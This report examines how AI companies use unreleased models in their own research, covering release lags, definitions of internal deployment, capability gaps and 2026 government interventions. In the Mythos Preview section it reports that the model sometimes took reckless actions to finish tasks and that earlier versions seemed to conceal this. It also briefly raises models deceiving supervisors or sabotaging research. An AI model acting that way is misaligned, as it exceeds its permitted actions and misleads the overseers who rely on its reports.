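# How AI companies use unreleased models in their own research, and what this does to the speed of AI self-improvement

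## What does it mean for a company to use a model before releasing it?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents, and sell access to them. Their own engineers and researchers also use these models to write code, run experiments or prepare training data, and some of that work goes into building the next model. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the ones after them.

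A company's staff normally have a model before its public launch, often by weeks or months, and a few models never go on general sale. Staff therefore don't have to wait for a launch to start work on the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. They thought it likely that a growing number of these systems would never be used anywhere else.

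### One model's path from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a convenient example because the company published the date its staff first got access to it. The date appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training, test results and risks.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Each correction changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is data generated by other models. Older models therefore contributed to the new one even at this stage. After pretraining, a model can continue a passage convincingly but makes a poor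 assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, complete tasks and behave as intended. Anthropic describes the behaviour it intends in a published document called Claude's constitution.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which the company can run like a finished model. Anthropic calls them "snapshots". In a narrower sense, an internal snapshot is a version that the company makes available to its staff, whether or not it ever releases that version to the public. A checkpoint that only the training team loads to see how a run is going is not an internal snapshot.

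A model can do useful work well before its training ends. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, collects passages in which companies have acknowledged this. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it gave staff several snapshots "for provisional internal use" throughout late-stage training, and that more and more staff used them. OpenAI has mentioned using a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was also "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A model therefore first becomes useful somewhere in post-training, once a snapshot follows instructions well enough to save its user time.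 This happens sooner for some tasks than for others, and the version staff first use may be rougher than any that customers see.

The clearest public date for the start of Mythos Preview's internal use is February 24, 2026, when Anthropic made a first early version available internally. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review first, its first such review. It wanted some assurance that the model would not do damage once connected to internal infrastructure. The review came before "widespread" internal use, so smaller groups may have used the model earlier.

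*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already argued that companies were wrong to focus their safety testing on public release. Testing a car or a toy before sale makes sense because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. But a powerful AI model can do harm before it is released: a thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. At a minimum, METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Anthropic's review came at that stage, but it examined alignment, that is, whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

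According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, a team drawn from several departments spent a day running about twelve lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. A day was too short to find the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview system card* quotes Anthropic's description of that period. The company had come to use the model quite broadly, often giving it more freedom to act than it gave earlier models and interacting with it less often. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so.

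Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic reports test results for the final snapshot of Mythos Preview, but staff began with an early one, so those tests must have come after internal use had begun. The 24-hour review was therefore the only check before staff at large could use the model, while the fuller round of safety testing, which included outside testers and government organisations, was a check before any public release.

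The last stage is release, which Mythos Preview only partly reached. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and on April 7 offered the model to a small number of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work only. By then, Anthropic's staff had had access to it for six weeks.

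### Measuring the head start

A model is unreleased until the public can use it. Mythos Preview was still unreleased on April 8, even though some people outside the company could use it.

Its successor is harder to classify as released or unreleased. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights, released in June 2026 in two configurations. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general release with extra classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on certain topics and send them to an older Opus model. These topics include cybersecurity, biology and frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up rival developers who may lack comparable safeguards, and it expects the AI development classifiers to leave the vast majority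 of AI research unaffected. Fable 5 is a released model by any ordinary standard, but a customer whose request triggers these classifiers gets an older model for the kind of work that drives recursive self-improvement.

Three intervals describe the timing, and it is easy to mix them up:

- Release lag is the time between a model's general availability to a company's staff and its availability to the public.
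- Release cadence is the interval between a company's successive public releases.
- Cycle time runs from the day one model can be used in research to the day the next model, built with its help, can be.

Suppose that staff get model A on January 1 and the public gets it on March 1. Staff then get model B, which A helped to build, on April 1, and the public gets B on July 1. The release lags are two months and three months. The cadence is four months, from March 1 to July 1. The cycle time is only three months, from January 1 to April 1. If research use starts on the day staff get each model, and the company releases both, the quantities fit together like this:

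cadence = cycle time + (release lag of B − release lag of A)

If the release lag is constant, an outsider sees the loop late but can still measure its speed correctly. The loop looks slower than it is if the lag is growing, and faster if the lag is shrinking. The formula also works only if every model in the chain is released to the public. A model that is kept internal, as Mythos Preview was except for access by partners, doesn't appear in the list of launches, so two turns of the loop may look like one long turn. Provisional snapshots add another error, because researchers can start using them before staff get general access, which is when the release lag starts.

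### The dispute over "internal deployment"

In software engineering, deploying a program means putting it into use, but researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" of an AI model covers. This disagreement affects what they think companies should report.

Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, which contrasts deployment "for use by the system's developer" with deployment to the public or to private customers. They added the word "exclusively", which is not in the passage they quote. Others define it similarly. Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo report, adapts its definition and adds that the exclusive period may be temporary or last for the model's whole life. He cites Meta's safety framework, which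 refers to models available only to Meta personnel, and a 2025 paper by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, which also allows for a few external experts.

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for privileged tasks, meaning "tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development, or operational infrastructure". These include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The definition applies whether or not the public can also use the model.

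| Situation | Exclusive access | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do AI research with a snapshot that nobody outside has | Covered | Covered |
| Only the company's legal department uses a new model, for contracts | Covered | Not covered |
| Staff do AI research with a model that outside partners also use | Not covered | Covered |
| Staff do AI research with a model on public sale | Not covered | Covered |
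| A trained model sits in storage and nobody may use it | Not covered | Not covered |

Read literally, the exclusive definition implies that Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed on April 7, when the partners got access, even though nothing may have changed for the researchers using it. This odd result is the best argument for the newer definition. Charnock and colleagues argue that the public has an interest in how much autonomy a company gives a model, what controls it has and how far it has automated its research, and that none of this depends on whether customers can buy the same model.

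The older definition is partly defensible. Stix and colleagues define the deployment of a *system*, which includes the weights and other parts such as prompts and retrieval databases. On that reading, a version that only staff can run, with fewer safeguards or wider permissions, might count as a separate system even when the public has the same weights. They also describe "privileged application" to high-value work such as AI research as a characteristic feature of internal deployment, but they do not define internal deployment by it.

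Exclusivity also matters in itself, because outsiders who cannot run a model cannot test what it can do or judge how much harm a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept this and want a separate name for such cases, "unreleased models". Separating the two ideas seems right. In this report, internal deployment means the use of a model inside the company that built it, for real work and not only for testing, whether or not the public can use it too. This is broader than privileged tasks, since it includes use by the legal department, and AI research is the part that is relevant to self-improvement. The definition still excludes the last row of the table, because a model in storage does not speed up anyone's research, although METR points out that possessing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft.

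The choice of words also matters legally. California already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, while Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment.

### Two questions about the loop

The speed of the loop depends on cycle time and on uplift, which is how many times faster a specified kind of work goes with AI than without it. Every model that researchers use counts toward uplift, whether or not it has been released. A company whose staff used only public models would still be running the loop, but with weaker tools than it could have had.

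How much outsiders can learn about the self-improvement loop depends heavily on whether the model has been released. Customers and independent researchers can test a public model as much as they like, but for unreleased models they depend on what the company chooses or is obliged to publish, and on the few evaluators that companies let in. In the spring of 2026, one of these evaluators gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Evaluators with access can still be limited in what they publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions,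 saying that it could accelerate other AI developers.

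## How long do companies use models before the public gets them?

In cases where both dates are known, companies use a model internally for between six weeks and six months before releasing it to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes the usual period as "weeks or months". Most cases can't be measured more exactly because companies announce the exact launch date but rarely publish the date on which their staff first got the model.

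### The known cases

The longest documented head start, also the oldest, was for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card, which Pistillo cites, the model was available inside the company for six months before its release in March 2023. This shows that a long head start is possible, but a case this old is weak evidence about what companies do now.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are much clearer. Anthropic gave staff access on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7, with access for partners only. Maheshwari and colleagues say the interval was "at least six weeks", which allows for the possibility that smaller groups used the model earlier.

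Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers on June 9, fifteen weeks after its staff got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is newer and more capable than Mythos Preview, so the fifteen weeks is how long customers waited for a model at least as capable as the one staff already had. Mythos Preview's own release lag has no end date. For cybersecurity work, the wait continued after June 9 because Fable 5's classifiers limit its performance in that field to about that of the older Claude Opus 4.8.

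For three other models from the first half of 2026, the companies acknowledged internal use but gave no starting date in the passages that Pistillo collects. These were Anthropic's provisional snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's pre-final version of GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic said it had used "substantially internally" before release. Their statements are consistent with a head start of one week or of three months.

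The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is a social media post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter essay, quotes the post. On September 5, 2026, Sottiaux wrote that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage while it "wasn't generally available". He added that productivity had risen so much that the company moved some of its plans six months ahead. The six months are how far OpenAI brought forward some launches, from the middle of 2027 to its DevDay conference, not how long staff had Astra before the public did. We can conclude only that Astra was public by September 5, and that staff had used it long enough to notice a difference and change their plans.

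Spending on AI per researcher at OpenAI roughly doubled between July 10 and August 15, according to a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that reads the figures from an OpenAI chart (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Staff getting access to Astra could explain the rise, but so could bigger budgets or new working habits, so the chart isn't enough to establish when they got it.

It is even harder to tell when Google starts using its models internally. Pistillo's list of models that companies used before release includes two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, but none from Google. METR gained access to Google's most capable internal models in the spring of 2026, which shows that Google has such models but not when its staff started using them.

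In the table, "inferred" marks a date or lag worked out from other evidence. The other dates and lags come from the companies, sometimes through the source named.

| Model | First internal use | Access for most staff | Public release | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No date | About September 2022 (inferred) | March 2023 | Six months | Pistillo |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | During late-stage training | No date | February 5, 2026 | Unknown | Pistillo |
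| Claude Mythos Preview | By February 24, 2026 | February 24, 2026 | None; partners only, from April 7, 2026 | Six weeks to partner access | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release | No date | April or May 2026 (inferred) | Unknown | Pistillo |
| GPT-5.5 | Before the final version | No date | By May 2026 (inferred) | Unknown | Pistillo |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before release | No date | June 9, 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic |
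| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | No date | By September 5, 2026 (inferred) | Unknown | Liberty |

### Why one model can have several lags

Even with complete records, the answer would depend on the starting date used. In a hypothetical case, a small research team first uses a model on January 4, most staff get it on February 1, training ends on February 22, and the public gets it on March 15. The time before public release could correctly be given as ten weeks from first use, six weeks from general staff access, or three weeks from the end of training.

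The right date to use depends on the question. For studying self-improvement, it is when the people who build the next model could first use this one, which may be the January date. The date when most staff got access better indicates when the whole company could benefit. The end of training matters for safety testing because the finished model doesn't exist until then.

The order of these dates can also vary. In the invented case, staff use the model while it is still in training. The same happened with Mythos Preview, whose first internal version was an early one, so its lag would be shorter than six weeks if counted from the end of training. If a company finished training before letting anyone use the model, counting from the end of training would give the longest lag.

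Release lag, as defined earlier, starts when staff generally get access to a model. Similarly, in a chart of Anthropic's models published in November 2026, METR placed each internal snapshot at the date when most employees could use it. This rule allows consistent comparisons between models, but it leaves out any earlier use by a smaller team.

Staff and customers may also not get quite the same model. dprkay noticed that two internal snapshots on METR's chart, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models, and guessed that each pair are different checkpoints of one pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress.

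### How far ahead the internal models are

How much a lag matters depends on how much better the unreleased model is than the public one, as well as on how many weeks the lag lasts. METR's chart measures this difference in capability with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark results into one score, and higher scores mean more capable models.

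In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post of November 24, 2026, Brinton used the chart to calculate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. He compared the two day by day, starting in late February with the early version of Mythos Preview and ending in late September with a snapshot labelled Model 4. The average gap was about 5 AECI points. He did this to support a proposal to restrict companies to publicly released models in their internal research.

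The gap rises to 5.4 points when he allows for the period when the public lost access to Fable 5, and a third version of the calculation gives 4.5. That period began three days after the launch. According to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they returned on July 1.

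The 5.4 figure also allows a rough estimate of Fable 5's lead over the public model below it. The withdrawal lasted 19 of the roughly 215 days in Brinton's period. To raise the whole average by 0.4 points, the gap must have grown by about 4.5 points on those days (0.4 × 215 ÷ 19). Brinton's averages are rounded, so the true figure could be a few points higher or lower.

The gap on a given day can differ from the average of 5 points, because it jumps when staff get a better model and shrinks when the public gets one. A public launch may also do little to close it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, its staff had been using Mythos Preview, which dprkay describes as much better, for at least six weeks. From February 24 to June 9, almost half of Brinton's seven-month period, staff had Mythos Preview while the public had only Opus and lesser models. His average therefore depends heavily on the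 unusual decision to withhold Mythos Preview, and a different seven months might have produced a different figure.

The figure also covers only one company. Nobody has published a similar calculation for OpenAI or Google, and doing so would require the kind of data on internal models that METR obtained from Anthropic.

### Converting points into months

AECI points have no everyday meaning, so it helps to turn the gap into time. The method is to divide it by the number of points that models gain in a year:

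gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Public models would take four months to close a 5-point gap if models gain 15 points a year, but only two months if they gain 30.

Under simple conditions, dividing the average gap between staff and public models by the rate of progress gives the release lag. Suppose a company's staff get a new model every four months, each 10 points better than the last, and the public gets each model two months after the staff do. Staff are then 10 points ahead for two months, level with the public for the next two, and so on. The average gap is 5 points and the rate of progress is 30 points a year. Dividing 5 by 30 gives a sixth of a year, or two months, which is the actual lag, even though the gap is never 5 points.

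Brinton's average is better understood as how far the best public model trailed the best internal one over those seven months. It cannot be the lag of any one model, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

dprkay puts the real rate of progress at 29 points a year, based on the recent trend on METR's chart. At that rate, Brinton's gap of 5 points is worth 2.1 months, or about nine weeks. This fits the known dates reasonably well. It is longer than the six weeks between staff access to Mythos Preview and its announcement, and shorter than the fifteen weeks that customers waited for Fable 5.

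Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, reports that progress has been about 1.9 times as fast as before once internal models are included. This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year (29 ÷ 1.9). dprkay suspects this near-doubling is recent and the rate for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5 times the old one, or about 22.5 points a year. The next table applies all three rates to Brinton's three results.

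| Rate of progress | Gap of 4.5 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (before the acceleration) | 3.6 months | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 22.5 points a year (dprkay's estimate for much of 2026) | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 29 points a year (recent trend on METR's chart) | 1.9 months | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |

The results depend much more on the rate than on which of Brinton's variants we choose. At any one rate, his three results differ by less than a month, but switching from the old rate to the new one halves them. The lower two rows are relevant to 2026. The top row shows how long the same gap would have taken to close at the old rate.

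The rate is also uncertain. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With an old rate of 15 points a year, an acceleration in this range means that a 5-point gap represents about six weeks to three months of progress. dprkay points out that the error bars on the scores are very large, and that the index itself may be biased towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. Two to three months is therefore a reasonable but imprecise estimate for Anthropic in 2026.

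By the same arithmetic, a fixed release delay puts a company further ahead of its customers when models improve faster. If models improve by 15 points a year, a company that releases every model two months late is on average 2.5 points ahead. At 29 points a year, the same delay puts it nearly 5 points ahead.

### Models that the public never gets

All these calculations use models that outsiders have heard of. Some models may never be released, and what outsiders know about those depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

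Mythos Preview is the best-known example. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on its system card, describes it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer at first kept entirely from the public. This can only be true of announced models, because GPT-4 was also unavailable to the public for six months before OpenAI introduced it. Anthropic notes that this was the first time it had published a system card for a model it was not making generally available. If it hadn't, outsiders might not have known about Mythos Preview until much later.

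On September 8, 2026, three days after Sottiaux's post about Astra, OpenAI revealed an unreleased model when it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The company said the solution came from a group of agents running a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". According to Liberty, around 10,000 agents were working at once.

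OpenAI was therefore already doing serious research with a better model when its customers had only just got Astra. Even on launch day, the public may not have a model as good as the one the staff use. Liberty adds that Astra may not have helped to build the newer model, since the timing may not fit.

Later that month, news came out that OpenAI had halted the roll-out of a new model. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gives safety concerns as the reason. Halting a roll-out keeps a model from customers, but does not by itself stop staff from using it. If staff keep using it, the company's head start over the public grows for as long as the halt lasts.

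Model 4, the last snapshot in Brinton's calculation, is known only by METR's label. Most of Anthropic's employees could use it by late September, and METR still listed it as an internal model in its November 5 assessment. If that listing was up to date, the head start had already lasted more than five weeks. dprkay guesses from the model's timing and high score that it belongs to the Mythos family, but no one can confidently match it to a product from the label alone.

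Models that are never released in any form are different from unreleased versions of a model. Companies routinely make unreleased versions, such as the training snapshots of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also makes "helpful only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used one to test Mythos Preview for dangerous capabilities. A count of all unreleased versions would be large, but most would be close variants of a model on sale.

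The number of complete models that companies have built, used and never mentioned is unknown. If a model never leaves the company and its staff don't mention it, outsiders have no launch or system card to learn from. Even when employees describe their work in public, it can be unclear which model they used. Liberty recalls that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude rewrite the company's desktop app as an experiment. The job took more than two weeks, and Cherny estimated that it involved thousands of agents, perhaps tens of thousands. Liberty first assumed that the agents were running on Mythos or Fable, but later wondered whether Cherny had been using a model that nobody outside Anthropic had heard of.

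## Why are models held back, and will the gap grow?

A model can be good enough for a company's own researchers long before it is ready for sale. Before a launch, the company tests how outsiders might misuse the model, builds filters to stop them, and turns the model into a product. Staff can use the model in the meantime. A company may also hold back a finished model because it would rather not share it, or because the government intervenes.

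### What delays a launch

Safety testing alone takes weeks. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for and fixing weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before first releasing it in June 2026.

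Companies also have to build the safeguards that they test. A model that can find security flaws is useful to criminals, so a public version needs classifiers and monitoring that a company may not need for its own engineers, whom it can supervise. These safeguards can annoy customers. Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass them, a change that it said had real drawbacks.

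Computing power is limited too, and a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and this trade-off came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to keep models internal. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Another expected companies to keep their largest models internal because serving them to the public is uneconomic, and to sell cheaper models trained on the larger models' outputs, a method called distillation.

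Rivals can distil a public model as well. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, think developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have probably relied on distillation a good deal. Rivals can also use a public model as a research assistant. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, asked why a company would give competitors tools that could speed up its own research. Their example was "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its engineers. Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development work are one compromise between withholding a model and releasing it without restrictions.

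The rest of the delay comes from ordinary business tasks. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, communications and legal work. He also includes the extra training a general product needs, since a model can help with AI research without being good at designing PowerPoint slides.

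### The government steps in

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with an export-control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports.

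The government relaxed the order in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). It then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

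Unlike the other causes of delay, this order also restricted internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It may have slowed some research. But it did not bar American employees from using the models, so the company still had an advantage over its customers, who had lost access completely.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the government's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

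An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. This review may not widen the gap if it overlaps with the company's own testing. If it starts only when everything else is finished, a full 30 days would add about 2.4 AECI points at the recent rate of 29 points a year (29 × 30 ÷ 365), nearly half the average gap that Brinton calculated for Anthropic.

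### The case for a growing gap

Patel expects the gap to grow for two reasons. First, as progress speeds up, the same release delay will leave public models further behind unreleased ones. Second, companies will choose longer delays, because releasing a model will have greater drawbacks and smaller benefits for them.

He argues that preparing a launch takes effort away from building the next model, and that this loss matters more to a company in a close race. He also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI that can do some white-collar jobs from start to finish is probably only a year or two away. If each launch then threatens another group of workers, companies may fear a public or government backlash, which they could avoid by using the models only for their own research.

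Patel thinks the benefits fall because a company would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to today's models. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes him supporting this with figures from a leaked investor letter. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and an estimated 70% or more of its computing power goes on training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

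If these figures are right, Anthropic's own use has risen from less than a ninth of its customers' use to about half, which means it has grown at least 4.5 times as fast. This is good evidence that internal work is becoming more important to the company.

It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would gain much if it stopped serving customers. If customers use less than 30% of its computing power, cutting them all off would give the company at most 43% more for its own purposes (30 ÷ 70), and it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the rest. Withholding only the newest model would free even less, since many customers would keep using an older one.

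The more immediate reason to withhold models may be that companies can't make them safe enough to sell. For *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release some of the models they are holding back, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have proved hard to control in internal tests. People at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

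The sources are anonymous and "many" could mean almost any share of the staff, but neither company denied in its reply that the debate was happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

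Anthropic's point matters because a model may be thought too dangerous to release for two different reasons. Keeping it internal removes most of the risk that a customer will use it to attack a computer network. But if the danger is that the model deceives the people supervising it, using it to build its successor could be worse than selling it. Patel uses this argument to support a rule that would tie research use to public release.

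### The case for continued releases

The need for revenue is the main pressure on companies to release their models. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that they have to show investors growing revenue to do it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. It also finds that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind that growth. A company that stopped releasing better models would soon be selling old ones in competition with open models like these.

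Competition has already shortened some delays. Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. They think companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation because competitors would get ahead if they waited. They estimate that working inside an AI company is like seeing 2.5 months into the future, though this estimate covers everything an employee learns and doesn't measure release lag.

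The record for 2026 fits their account better than Patel's prediction of longer delays. Customers waited fifteen weeks for a model at least as good as Mythos Preview, a long wait, but shorter than the ones for GPT-4 and o1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though one of its leaders thought having the model to itself had been the company's biggest competitive advantage.

Patel's arithmetic holds up much better. At the old rate of 15 AECI points a year, a six-month delay leaves the public 7.5 points behind, while at 29 points a year, a fifteen-week delay leaves it 8.4 points behind. The public can therefore be further behind than it used to be even though the delay is shorter.

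Companies also like to show off what they have built. Field and colleagues list a culture of boasting among the pressures that spread AI capabilities, and being known for the best models presumably helps a company recruit. But in 2026, companies found that they could boast about a model without releasing it. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes solution while withholding the model that produced it, and Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Restricting access can also be good publicity. After Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a select group, the board of an Asian bank summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could join, according to the magazine article *Release tension* (2026).

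Leaks do even less to close the gap. News of Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it, and a podcast episode titled *Claude Mythos* discussed the leak. People outside the company learned that the model existed, but they still couldn't use it. A leak of research methods would help rivals catch up, and theft of the weights would give the thief the model itself, but neither would give the public access.

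The capability gap is therefore likely to grow if progress keeps speeding up, even if companies take no longer to release their models. Whether the delays get longer depends largely on competition. Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten them in the near term, but think they could lengthen if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its own research. That company would then have less to fear from a rival's launch.

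A company could also keep its frontier models internal and sell products built on them. Mills reports that some people favour this approach, with products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit but would find it harder to tell how good the underlying models were.

### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before the events of 2026. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

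Twenty of them gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company, since Meta, for instance, had a more open culture than OpenAI. The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, but for the broader claim that companies or governments will increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. Someone who expects companies to sell weaker versions could agree with that claim.

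The researchers gave these reasons:

| Reason | Favours | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Governments would intervene | Public release | 7 |
| Some companies' business model or culture favours openness | Public release | 6 |
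| Outside experts can find valuable uses | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets would get out anyway | Public release | 3 |

The counts show how often a reason came up, not how much weight it carried. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. It found ten of them through professional connections and recommendations, and another seven through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the sample probably leans towards people who already took recursive self-improvement seriously. One author coded the reasons with no second person to check them, and the team used Claude to sort the participants' predictions into categories. The results are a useful collection of arguments, but we can't use them to estimate what share of AI researchers hold each view.

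In June 2026 the US government took two models away from the public and limited the release of a third. So far, the researchers who mentioned government have been mostly wrong about its effect on releases. They expected it to stop companies from keeping powerful models to themselves, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that tried.

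## What do unreleased models do in research, and how much do they speed it up?

Inside AI companies, unreleased models write and review code, run experiments, monitor training and help interpret results. Staff who use them estimate that they get several times as much done as they would without AI. Early access accounts for only a small part of this gain, because staff without the newest model would still have the best public one.

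### What the models do

Companies mostly use unreleased models as agents, which work through tasks by themselves, running programs and checking the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how the work of the company's coding agents changed during the year. In January, they mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of their work.

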